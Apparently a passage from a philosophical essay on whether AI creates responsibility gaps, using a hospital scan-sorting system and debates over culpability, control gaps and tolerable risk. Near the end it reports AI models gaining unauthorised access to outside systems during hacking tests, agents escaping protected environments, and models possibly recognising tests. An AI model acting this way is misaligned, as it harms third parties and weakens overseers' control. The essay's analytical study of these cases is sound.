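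The duty comes from what Goetze calls moral entanglement. Parents shape how their child behaves, and nobody can say exactly where their influence ends and the child's own agency begins. Computing professionals have a similar relationship with a learning system. They choose its training data and reward signals, and decide when training is complete. The system's later behaviour is in one sense its own, but it also carries out intentions they built into it. Their professional role gives them a further reason to respond, since they are best placed to anticipate harm and correct the system.

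On this view, the developer's engineers should apologise to the patient's family, help them make sense of what happened, and change the system so that it does not clear such scans again. They may also owe the family compensation, if that is possible. Goetze extends the duty to people who decide to use a system, so the head of radiology has obligations too. Goetze adds that if a system does good, its makers may take some credit, as proud parents do.

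Goetze says a person has stronger reasons to take responsibility the more central the connection is to her identity. This works well for parents. But it implies that an engineer whose work is central to her identity would owe the family more than a colleague who wrote the same code but does the job only to pay the rent, even though the family would see no difference between them. Goetze could answer that professional duties don't depend on how someone feels about the job, but then the duties seem to come from the role, and identity explains little.

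### A family that wants someone to blame

Suppose the head of radiology meets the patient's family. She explains why the hospital bought the system and what the trial showed, says she is sorry, and describes what has changed since. The family listens but still wants to know whose fault it was.

The meeting may help them find out. Kiener sees answering as partly a way to investigate, and he allows blame if someone turns out to have been careless. But without access to the hospital's records and the developer's tests, the family can't easily tell whether the account they hear is honest.

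If nobody was careless, the most that anyone can truthfully give the family is recognition of their loss and an assurance that people took it seriously. Kiener thinks this should be enough. He argues in *AI and Responsibility* that once there is a fair and workable practice of answering, it is unclear what further need blame would serve, and that people who believe in gaps should explain what that need is. They could start by saying that blame marks what happened as a wrong, while a careful person's apology may leave the family feeling that they have suffered a misfortune that was politely acknowledged. That doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. But if we define a gap by the blame that seems fitting, as Köhler, Roughley and Sauer do, the gap remains even if the head of radiology answers every question. Kiener concedes something close to this in his 2022 paper, where he claims to close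 a gap in answerability but not necessarily one in liability to blame.

Champagne and Tonkens admit that punishing a commander who accepted the punishment in advance may not satisfy victims, but they think some fair retribution is better than none. A family who knew the commander had done nothing wrong might not find much comfort in it.

Asking people to answer without fault is easier to justify to them than punishing them without fault, because giving an explanation and an apology is a far lighter burden than a prison sentence. Still, the lorry driver will probably have to do this only once in his life. If a sorting system reads a million scans a year and wrongly clears one in ten thousand, its engineers could owe answers to a hundred families every year, even if it misses fewer cancers than doctors would. They could hardly meet all the families, and a standard letter would offer them little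 recognition.

Relying on volunteers has another drawback. The most conscientious people are the most likely to come forward, so a junior engineer may face the family while the executive who set the deadlines stays silent. Attaching answerability to particular posts, as Kiener suggests, would prevent this if the posts were senior enough. Whoever holds such a post also needs access to the records and the authority to change or withdraw the system, because otherwise she would be apologising for decisions she could not explain or reverse.

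## The case that a single "responsibility gap" is the wrong diagnosis

Suppose a hospital's system for sorting scans misses a patient's cancer. When the head of radiology meets the family, she may be able to justify buying the system but not explain why it cleared the scan. Justifying the purchase and explaining the error may be different problems. Some philosophers think that talk of "the responsibility gap" treats several problems as one. Others think the notion of a gap is confused, and would ask instead whether the machine was under as much control as it should have been.

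### Four gaps in one hospital

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI threatens four kinds of responsibility, for partly different reasons.

The culpability gap is the one that worried Matthias. Culpability means blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and AI weakens it by giving people legitimate excuses. Many parties contribute to what a learning system does, and perhaps none of them can predict or prevent a particular error. The developer's engineers didn't know what the sorting system would learn from the hospital's biopsy results, and the head of radiology didn't know how it would use them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that companies and bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machines could learn.

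They use "moral accountability" to mean something close to answerability. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to give a patient the reasons for her diagnosis, because neither she nor the designers can say how the system reached its result. Commercial secrecy makes this worse, because developers often hide how their products work even when they understand it.

Public accountability is officials' duty to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. Officials who dealt with citizens in person used to have wide discretion over individual cases. Much of that discretion has moved to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work the public rarely sees. Suppose a health authority uses software to decide which patients get a scan first. A councillor asks why people in one district wait longer, and the authority replies that the contractor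 will not disclose the rule for ranking patients.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking obligation to prevent harms and promote goals. Here the gap has two forms. Some people do not recognise their obligation, such as an engineer who believes that only the hospital is responsible for patient safety. Others recognise it but lack the skill or motivation to act on it. A radiologist may know that she should overrule the system when it is wrong, but nobody has trained her to spot its errors and her managers want scans read quickly.

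A remedy for one of these gaps can leave the others open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think more explainable AI is neither sufficient nor necessary to restore responsibility, though many people hope it will. If specialists worked out a month later why the system cleared the scan, that would not show that anyone could have prevented the error. And a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour may be to blame for a crash even if nobody can explain it.

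They also criticise a more relaxed view, which Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended in 2016. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept AI failures if the risks are fairly spread and as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable care for AI. They warn that leaving this to engineers may worsen the culpability gap instead of solving it, because engineers may honestly believe that nobody is to blame when well-informed outsiders would disagree. They point out that courts have become less willing to let doctors' own opinion settle what counts as medical negligence.

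### Whether the four belong together

Da Silva objects that grouping these problems "risks confusion". Solving the other problems would not remove the mismatch he calls a responsibility gap. Even if the hospital published everything it knows about the system and trained all its staff, the blame anyone deserves for the patient's death might still fall short.

The fourth gap, in active responsibility, fits least well. If the engineer ought to have known that patient safety was partly her job, she was negligent, and the family has someone to blame. So a gap in active responsibility can help close a gap in culpability. It does so only if her ignorance was blameworthy, which is less clear if her whole education taught her that safety was someone else's concern.

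Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can reply that the gaps worsen one another. People who never have to explain their choices may take less care and so cause more accidents. Da Silva could accept this, since distinct problems can still affect one another. His objection is convincing as a point about definitions, but it gives a hospital no reason to work on only one of the gaps.

Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, uses a similar division to argue that there is no culpability gap but there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility. On this view, partial or indirect control is enough for blame, and if nobody was malicious, reckless or negligent, the harm is blameless and nobody should demand a culprit. The accountability gap is largely psychological, because people who rely heavily on automated systems come to feel that the results are not their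 own. A radiologist who spends all day approving a machine's suggestions could easily come to feel this way.

That is a real danger, but a person can be responsible without feeling responsible. Khomkhunsorn describes people failing to meet a responsibility they have, whereas Matthias thought they had none. The denial of a culpability gap also depends on a lenient view of the knowledge condition, which Khomkhunsorn sets aside because people who deploy AI where lives are at stake should be able to foresee the risks. This won't persuade anyone who thinks blame requires foreseeing the particular kind of failure that occurred.

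Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the different senses of responsibility, denying that technology creates a gap at all. As Da Silva summarises the approach, another practice, such as giving reasons, can sometimes fill what looks like a gap in accountability. This works when people wanted reasons. A patient who is upset that a machine moved her down the waiting list may be satisfied once a doctor explains the decision and checks it. It works less well for a bereaved family that already has an explanation and wants to know whose fault the death was.

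In a later article, *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Tigard considers how we can and cannot hold the machines themselves responsible. Engineers can correct a system after an error, which is part of what we hope to achieve when we hold a person to account. But the family would be unlikely to see that correction as an apology.

### The people who are owed reasons

Most of this discussion concerns whether the person who might be responsible had enough control and knowledge. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) also considers the people *to whom* that person is responsible. He calls them the "patients" of responsibility, using the word in its old philosophical sense of those affected by an action.

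This gives a second reason to want AI that people can explain. A doctor should understand the system so that she knows what she is doing, but she also owes reasons to the people affected by her decisions. An explanation can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. A technical chart showing which parts of a scan influenced the result might help a radiologist catch errors but mean nothing to the family. Lazar thinks public institutions owe explanations first to the political community. Coeckelbergh's account is closer to what the family wants, because it starts with the people affected.

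He also counts "many things", besides many hands, among the possible causes, since AI works with sensors, other software and data that people collected at different times. After the crash of Lion Air flight 610, one of the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, reports suggested that a sensor had malfunctioned. In the hospital, a worn-out scanner might have produced such a poor image that the sorting software was not the main problem.

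If nobody can explain why the system cleared the scan, the family will not get the reasons they are owed. Coeckelbergh asks whether society should use systems so fast that nobody can intervene, and we can ask the same about systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

### The incoherence argument

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that a responsibility gap is impossible. They define it as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. An artificial agent may be a machine or an organisation. Their argument runs as follows:

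1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. No human being can be blamed for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to attribute it.
5. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. So the first two statements cannot both be true.

The first two lines restate the definition, and the third follows from how they use the word "fitting". The fourth applies the general principle that nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. For example, the radiologist on duty has no reason to travel back in time and look at the scan, because she can't.

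The last step does not quite follow. Line 5 is the claim that somebody can be blamed, while line 2 rules out only human beings. If a company can bear blame, both parts of the definition can be true of something it did. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks themselves say that blaming the company would close such a gap. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the artificial agent cannot bear blame, which most writers accept for present AI.

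The word "can" causes more trouble. If an employee switches off a safety check at a hospital and the hospital then loses the logs, it seems to have every reason to blame whoever did it, but it can't, because it doesn't know who that was. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks set such problems of evidence aside, so by "can be blamed" they must mean that somebody meets the conditions for blame. Line 4 then means that there is reason to blame only where someone is blameworthy, so it is no longer a principle about impossible actions. The claim about blameworthiness may well be true, but it is very close to what the pessimists dispute.

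Pessimists can also avoid the contradiction by wording their claim carefully. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer require only that blame *seems* fitting, and blame can seem fitting when it isn't. Someone who says that somebody ought to be responsible may mean only that it would be better if somebody were, just as we can say that children ought not to die of cancer without implying that anyone could have saved them.

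The argument doesn't apply to Himmelreich's definition, because that definition depends on whether a human who did the same thing would be responsible and doesn't mention fitting blame. The cleared scan can meet all of the definition's three conditions at once.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks separately object that this definition makes an "anthropomorphic mistake" by comparing a machine with a responsible adult. On their view, a young child is a better comparison because a machine lacks moral agency, and nobody thinks responsibility is missing when we do not blame a young child.

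This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the human comparison as proof that blame is due. But the child is a less reassuring example than they suggest. If a hospital let a six-year-old file scans and the child missed a tumour, we would ask who had given a child that job rather than blame the child. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would welcome that question. They distinguish a machine's operators from its "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think people often believe in gaps because they overlook the enablers' indirect blame.

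### Control gaps

They propose the control gap instead. An agent has a control gap if its actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has too little of it. A self-driving car has none, but engineers can make it imitate moral control, for instance by designing it to brake for pedestrians.

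The gap is a deficiency in the machine that the enablers have a duty to prevent or close. It exists when the machine exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke take this to mean that a machine is acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that the standard for machines may be higher, because we might forgive weaknesses in people that we would not forgive in a product.

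Control gaps are useful to look for because they can exist before anyone gets hurt. If the sorting system starts clearing every scan from one machine after a routine repair, the gap opens on the day of the repair, and the hospital has a chance to find it before a patient dies. There are also several ways to close a control gap. In theory, engineers could turn the system into a moral agent. More realistically, the hospital could give its radiologists what they need to understand and correct the system, the developer could make it refuse unfamiliar kinds of scan, or a regulator could forbid its use on patients who have had cancer before.

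The account is weaker on blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if a machine has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty and are in principle to blame. Whether this is right depends on what we mean by risk. If we mean what a careful person could have foreseen, a careful hospital has no control gap, even the day before its system fails. If we mean the actual danger, there may be a control gap that nobody could have discovered and nobody is to blame for.

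They seem to prefer the first reading, since they say a blameless accident always falls within the range of acceptable risk. But then we cannot tell whether the hospital had a control gap without first working out whether anyone was at fault, which is what the family asked.

### Tracking and tracing

One of their remedies, meaningful human control, takes its name from debates about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control without saying exactly what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based their definition on Fischer and Ravizza's concept of guidance control. They treat the machine, its users and the surrounding organisation as one decision-making system. Having a person present is not enough, particularly if she only presses a button when a light comes on.

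Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well, but it relied on snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Its answers were often correct, but they did not track the difference between the animals. A scan-sorting system could go wrong in the same way if it learned to recognise the portable scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients.

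The reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers, not only those of the person at the controls. They can also be bad reasons, so a system under meaningful human control may still do wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the condition to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The legal process focused on the operator in the car. But the car's behaviour also reflected Uber's wish to test unfinished technology on public roads and the state authorities' wish to attract technology companies. They therefore think that Uber and the authorities both owe the public an explanation and probably share the blame.

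The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understand what the system can and can't do, and appreciate that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the drunk driver, whose responsibility derives from his earlier choices, and extend the idea to several people. A pilot who relies on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let him do his duty in an emergency. If he could not reasonably have discovered a flaw, responsibility may trace back to the designers instead.

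A system can meet either condition without the other. Suppose the sorting system meets the tracking condition because it responds only to signs of cancer and becomes more cautious when doctors decide it should. But the engineers who know its limits regard safety as the hospital's concern, while the head of radiology takes safety seriously but has never learned the limits. The system then fails the tracing condition, because no one person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

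Suppose that a second hospital's system sorts scans partly by scanner type, so tracking fails. The head of radiology has read an audit describing this, but she uses the system anyway to shorten the queue. Tracing still succeeds, because she knows how the system sorts scans and that she will have to answer for the results.

The first hospital is safer than the second, but a death there might leave nobody clearly at fault, unless some manager should have noticed that knowledge and duty had ended up with different people. If the second hospital's system misses a cancer, the family will know whom to blame. So tracking mostly protects patients, and responsibility depends mostly on tracing. Even tracing only identifies someone who might be to blame, because that person may have taken every reasonable care.

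### Doing without "responsibility"

In *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022), Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs argues that talk of responsibility hides the complexity of moral situations, and that more specific moral terms would be more useful. In the hospital case, we could ask whether the purchase was justified, whether the developer was honest about the test results, whether leaving scans unread broke a duty to patients, and what the hospital owes the family now. These questions are more likely to get clear answers than "Who is responsible?".

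Heinrichs suggests that gaps seem to appear only if we overlook this complexity and treat AI tools as a kind of agent. The point about agency is a good reply to Himmelreich's definition, which requires an agent, but it is less effective against Köhler and his colleagues' definition, which doesn't. Even if every one of the narrower questions were answered, the family could still think that the answers together were not enough.

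*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) also locates the problem in how we think about responsibility rather than in advanced technology. It presents the dispute as one about metaphysical priority, or what depends on what. On one view, blaming a person is appropriate because she is already responsible, so new blaming practices could at most help people live with a gap. On the other, our practices of blaming people determine what it is to be responsible, so a society might close a gap by changing them.

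Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI creates gaps but denies that they are new or threaten anything we should care about. Gogoshin would rather examine how moral decisions are made and the people and agendas behind AI.

### Solving the problem or changing the subject

Imagine a hospital that has taken all this advice. Its doctors can explain how the scan-sorting system works, its managers answer to the public, and its engineers know their duties. The system tracks signs of cancer and misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, and someone who understands its limits is in charge of it. One day it clears a scan with a tumour that any radiologist would have seen, and the patient dies.

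Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this an accident within the range of acceptable risk, for which no blame is fitting. A pessimist would say that a death like this still calls for more blame than anyone deserves. The idea of a control gap doesn't settle who is right about this patient's death, and neither does a list of four gaps or a theory of human control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks rely instead on the simpler point, which Königs and Köhler had already made, that bad outcomes are not always somebody's fault.

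Few hospitals are run this well. In the original case, nobody looked at any of the cleared scans, and the system went on changing after the hospital's trial had ended. Someone at the hospital or the developer may have been careless to let the system keep learning without testing it again. There seems to be a gap when we ask who controlled the sorting of this particular scan, because nobody did.

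## Does unpredictability excuse the people who build and deploy a system?

Anyone who tested the sorting system properly could have predicted that it would wrongly clear some scans, and roughly how many, though nobody at the hospital could have predicted that it would clear this particular patient's scan. Whether unpredictability excuses the people behind the system depends first on whether blame requires that they could have predicted this particular error, or only that some errors like it would occur.

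### Single outputs and error rates

Matthias's argument depends on the claim that blame requires predicting the specific output, which is why he dismisses statistical knowledge of how often machines err. If knowing the error rate were enough for blame, he would lose his main reason for clearing the elevator company, which could have measured how often its system leaves passengers stranded.

We don't usually require people to have foreseen the specific harm before we blame them for it. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian could not have known that he would hit that person, or anyone at all, since most drunk drivers get home without an accident. We blame him because he knew, or should have known, that driving drunk makes accidents more likely. Similarly, a hospital that hires a radiologist can't predict which tumours she will miss, but it can check her training and her record.

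A stronger argument for the pessimist is that people can't know the rate or the kind of errors a learning machine will make either. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) provides material for this argument, though it rejects Matthias's conclusion. It discusses "probably approximately correct" learning, a mathematical theory of what a learning program can guarantee. The designer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. A problem counts as learnable if, for any such choice, some program can, with a reasonable amount of computation and a probability of at least 1 − δ, produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, training has at least a 95 percent chance of producing a program that misjudges no more than one new scan in a thousand.

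Even that guarantee doesn't indicate which scans the program will misjudge or how disastrous those errors will be. It also holds only if the new scans come from the same source as the training examples. Many real problems don't meet the theory's conditions, so engineers usually test the program on examples it has not seen instead. Marino and Tamburrini point out that good test results can still mislead if the examples were unrepresentative or the program has learned their quirks. In one set of experiments, fitting such quirks reduced a learning method's accuracy by 10 to 25 percent on most problems.

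An error rate therefore describes how a system performs at a particular time on a particular kind of case. If the hospital buys a new scanner, or the system keeps learning, last year's rate may no longer hold. Matthias's point is strongest here, because learning in use can change how often a machine errs as well as when. But the hospital can measure the rate again, and a user who could easily have done so but didn't has a poor excuse.

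Measuring the error rate also changes the defence the hospital can offer. It can no longer use the excuse that it couldn't have known about the risk, but it may be able to offer a justification, that it knew about the risk and the risk was worth taking.

### Twenty missed cancers

Suppose that the hospital's doctors would miss 300 cancers a year if they read every scan themselves, and that the system misses 100. Eighty of those 100 are so faint that the doctors would have missed them too, but the other 20 are plain enough that any doctor would have caught them. Nobody can predict which patients will be among the 20.

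So the system catches 220 cancers that the doctors would have missed. Replacing the doctors with the system helps 220 patients a year and harms 20.

Missing the 80 faint tumours creates no gap in blame under Himmelreich's comparison with a human, because a doctor who missed them would not be to blame. A doctor who missed one of the other 20 would normally be negligent, so those misses may create gaps if nobody at the hospital or the developer is to blame.

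Suppose first that the head of radiology ran a proper trial, learned roughly these figures, and repeats the trial every few months. She knows that about 20 patients a year will suffer because of her choice, and that more than ten times as many would suffer if she chose differently. If she had no better option, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

Now suppose she skipped the trial and trusted the sales brochure, and the system happens to perform just as well. She was careless with every patient's scan, but her carelessness made no difference to the 20 cases, because a trial would have shown her that the system was better than her doctors and she would still have bought it. Similarly, if a driver never has her brakes checked and hits a child who runs out from behind a van, but the brakes worked perfectly, the driver is to blame for neglecting them but not for the accident. But if a trial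 would have shown that half of the 20 cases came from one old scanner that the hospital could have replaced, the woman who skipped the trial would be to blame for those ten.

Finally, suppose that a rival system at the same price misses only five of the plain tumours and is otherwise just as good, and that the head of radiology knew this but didn't want the trouble of changing suppliers. Fifteen of the 20 errors were avoidable, and she is to blame for them even though she couldn't have predicted which patients they would affect.

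The hospital may also have had a safer option without buying anything, which was to have a doctor look carefully at every cleared scan. No doctor would have missed the 20 plain tumours, so this would have caught them all. Whether anyone is to blame for the 20 then depends on whether the hospital could have found the staff, and on what other patients would have lost if it had. These are familiar questions about running a hospital, and they have little to do with the software's unpredictability.

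### Tolerable risk

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) give a general account of when such errors are nobody's fault. They say that every engineered system has a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have. This depends on what the system is worth, how bad its failures would be, what it would cost to make it more reliable, and who would bear these burdens. If a bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make it survive such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

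One bad result usually can't show whether a drug was good enough. Simpson and Müller's example is the malaria drug Mefloquine. Suppose it ought to make no more than one patient in a thousand hallucinate. If Andy takes it and hallucinates, we can't tell whether the drug meets that standard until we know how many other patients hallucinated. If it does, the company may owe Andy compensation, but it is not to blame for his hallucinations. Simpson and Müller therefore accept that some harms leave nobody to blame, but they deny that this is a good enough reason to ban the technology.

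A scan-sorting system is more like a drug than a bridge, in that some failures are tolerated. Suppose the tolerance level allows 20 plain misses a year and the system makes 60. Somebody probably failed to test or maintain it. If a patient died because the system missed her tumour in January, it is better to blame people for the risk they imposed on her that month, and to treat the yearly count only as evidence of how large that risk was. Otherwise, whether anyone is to blame for her death would seem to depend on what happens to other patients by December, which is odd.

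Simpson and Müller require autonomous weapons to put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and to keep that risk as low as technology allows. They compare the weapons to a dam above a village that often floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are still better off if it makes them less likely to drown.

For Simpson and Müller, fewer deaths overall would not be enough to justify a policy. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but does so by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. The second policy is objectionable because those million people have no reason of their own to accept it. Simpson and Müller would allow a policy that helps some people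 more than others, provided it raises nobody's risk and no equally good policy would share the benefit more evenly.

The hospital's choice passes this test if the 20 could be anyone. If it scans 100,000 patients a year, each patient's risk of a missed cancer falls from 0.3 percent to 0.1 percent, and everyone has a reason to prefer that, including those who turn out to be unlucky. But suppose all 20 come from a group of 1,000 patients with metal implants, among whom doctors would have missed only three cancers. Their risk rises from 0.3 percent to at least 2 percent. The head of radiology can't justify this to them by pointing to the benefit for everyone else, particularly if she could have had a doctor read those 1,000 scans. She therefore needs to know how many errors the system makes, what kinds they are, and who suffers from them.

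The second condition is too strict if taken literally. A hospital required to make the risk as low as technology allows would have to spend its whole budget on scans. Simpson and Müller's own bridge example shows that cost matters, so the condition should probably require only precautions that are worth their cost.

They also compare a company that releases an untested AI system to someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets her drive alone. Doing so is negligent even if she nearly has the skill, but it is no longer negligent once she has passed a test.

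### How much a person must foresee

When someone skips a test and a patient dies months later, any blame for the death has to be based on the decision to skip the test. It is hard to say how much of what happened the person must have been able to foresee at the time to be blamed for it.

Fischer and Tognazzini discuss this with an example from the philosopher Manuel Vargas. As a teenager, Jeff sees that rude, arrogant boys are popular and decides to become like them. He succeeds so well that years later, as a manager, he lays off his employees cruelly without noticing it. Vargas doubts that a teenager could have foreseen this. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff did not need to foresee the layoffs, as long as he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly.

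But any harm is foreseeable if we describe it loosely enough. Everyone who switches on a machine knows that something might go wrong. If knowing this were enough for blame, people would be to blame for any harm that followed from a careless act, however strange.

One way to draw the line, familiar from negligence law, is to ask what made the earlier choice careless. Giving a small child a loaded gun is careless because the child may shoot someone. If the child instead drops the gun on a playmate's foot and breaks a toe, that carelessness does not make the adult to blame for the injury. Similarly, it is careless for the hospital to let a system keep learning without retesting it, because the system may start to miss cancers. If it does so in a way nobody had imagined, by clearing every scan from one machine after a routine repair, the hospital is still to blame, because the tests were meant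 to guard against missed cancers. If the computer instead overheats and starts a fire, the failure to retest does not make the hospital to blame for the fire.

If a machine fails in a way nobody had seen before, that does not excuse someone who neglected a precaution against the type of harm it caused. But this test does not help where nobody neglected a precaution, and it is difficult to apply to AI agents, whose possible harms are too varied to list.

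### When ignorance is someone's fault

People often fail to take precautions because they don't know they need to. In a 1983 article on culpable ignorance, the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. A recent medical journal would have warned him, but he had not read it. When he treats the baby, he does what he believes is best. It is not obvious whether he is to blame for the injury or only for failing to read the journal.

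H. L. A. Hart thought it could be fair to punish someone for negligence if the person had the capacity and a fair opportunity to take care. On that view the doctor has no excuse, because he was able to read the journal and had time to. Zimmerman would still excuse him unless he had knowingly done wrong at some point.

With AI, people often know that there is something they don't know. Alexandra Frye, a consultant on responsible AI, uses this point in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. She borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which covers questions we know we can't answer, and opaque ignorance, which covers questions we haven't thought to ask. Companies already know that AI systems do worse when the world differs from their training data, that chatbots invent facts, and that people behave differently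 when they rely on machines. They can test and monitor for these problems, so Frye thinks it is no defence to say that the model learned something nobody programmed.

This is convincing for known types of failure, though it doesn't show how much testing is enough. Frye follows the business ethicist Daryl Koehn in saying that we should judge the company less harshly for failures nobody could have foreseen. But they think it still has to repair the system quickly, tell people honestly what happened and compensate them, which even a blameless company can have a duty to do.

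### What frontier developers know

The hospital can count missed cancers. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have a harder time measuring failures because the ones that worry them most are rare, varied or still hypothetical.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking skill. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left the connection live. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of the model's work. The fourth was in a set of records that this search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

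The wrong setup was an ordinary human mistake, and whoever made it can't use the model's unpredictability as an excuse. The model's behavior once it had a live connection may have surprised people the first time, but surprise would be a much weaker excuse now. The figure of four incidents in 481 million records doesn't measure how often the model breaks into something when it has the opportunity, because it may never have had one in most of those records.

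Rare disasters are especially hard to measure. If a developer runs a million independent tests without a disaster, then by a standard statistical rule it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. A model with a rate near that limit could still cause about 3,000 disasters in a billion uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

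The report nevertheless concludes that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. A commentary also titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's previous rating was "very low".

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's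 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

A company can therefore be right that a risk is low without having good evidence for it. The head of radiology who trusted the brochure was in the same position, except that she could have run a trial. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had developed an unwanted behaviour during training, and that the company had not found the exact cause.

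Smith's doctor could have read the journal. If Cotra is right, frontier developers can't look up how often such failures will occur, because nobody knows yet. Their ignorance is then not negligent in itself, at least if they are making a serious effort to reduce it. But they know they are ignorant, so the harder question is whether they should go ahead anyway.

### Uncertainty and recklessness

Four advocacy groups think unpredictability should not excuse the people who build and deploy an AI system. In November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

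Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies and their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The complaint also alleges that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from their protected environments and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know their systems don't reliably do what the companies intend, and know of no dependable way to control them.

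Knowing about a risk makes a company reckless only if taking the risk is unjustified. The quotations are good evidence that these companies knew about the risks, and they make it very hard for the companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. They are much weaker evidence that a particular release was unjustified. Amodei's figure is about the future of AI as a whole, including systems that don't yet exist and other companies' decisions. Companies also have legal reasons to warn investors about every serious risk they can think of.

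The groups also complain that the companies do not understand how their models work internally. This matters less where trials can show how often something goes wrong, as Lazar accepts is the case in medicine. It is more serious for the worst failures, because frontier developers have neither an explanation for them nor a reliable estimate of how often they happen.

The admissions themselves are not the offence. A company that never searched its records or published its doubts would be more to blame, even though it would have given the plaintiffs less to quote.

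The companies have largely given up the excuse, so they need a justification. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints one from Amodei, who argues that a company can raise the whole industry's standards by showing how to build the technology responsibly, and that it can do this far better if its own models are among the most capable. If that is true, people may be safer with Anthropic in the race than without it. Simpson and Müller accept the same kind of reason for the dam.

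But villagers below a dam would face floods even without it, whereas frontier companies create much of the danger they say they are reducing. Their argument therefore depends on what the other companies would do if one stopped. Simpson and Müller consider a similar argument, that it is pointless for one country to give up autonomous weapons because others will build them anyway. They answer that most countries agreed to give up anti-personnel landmines in a 1997 treaty. Amodei's claim about raising standards is different, but it is also weaker if companies or governments could agree to slow down.

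Simpson and Müller also describe a world, borrowed from *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads have cars and everyone else walks. The pedestrians never agreed to the danger and gain nothing from the cars, so somebody is to blame every time a car hits one of them. When an escaped AI agent breaks into an organisation's systems, that organisation is rather like one of the pedestrians, even though many people benefit from AI and nearly everyone may in time. A company that runs such agents owes the organisation better precautions than it would owe a customer who had accepted the risk.

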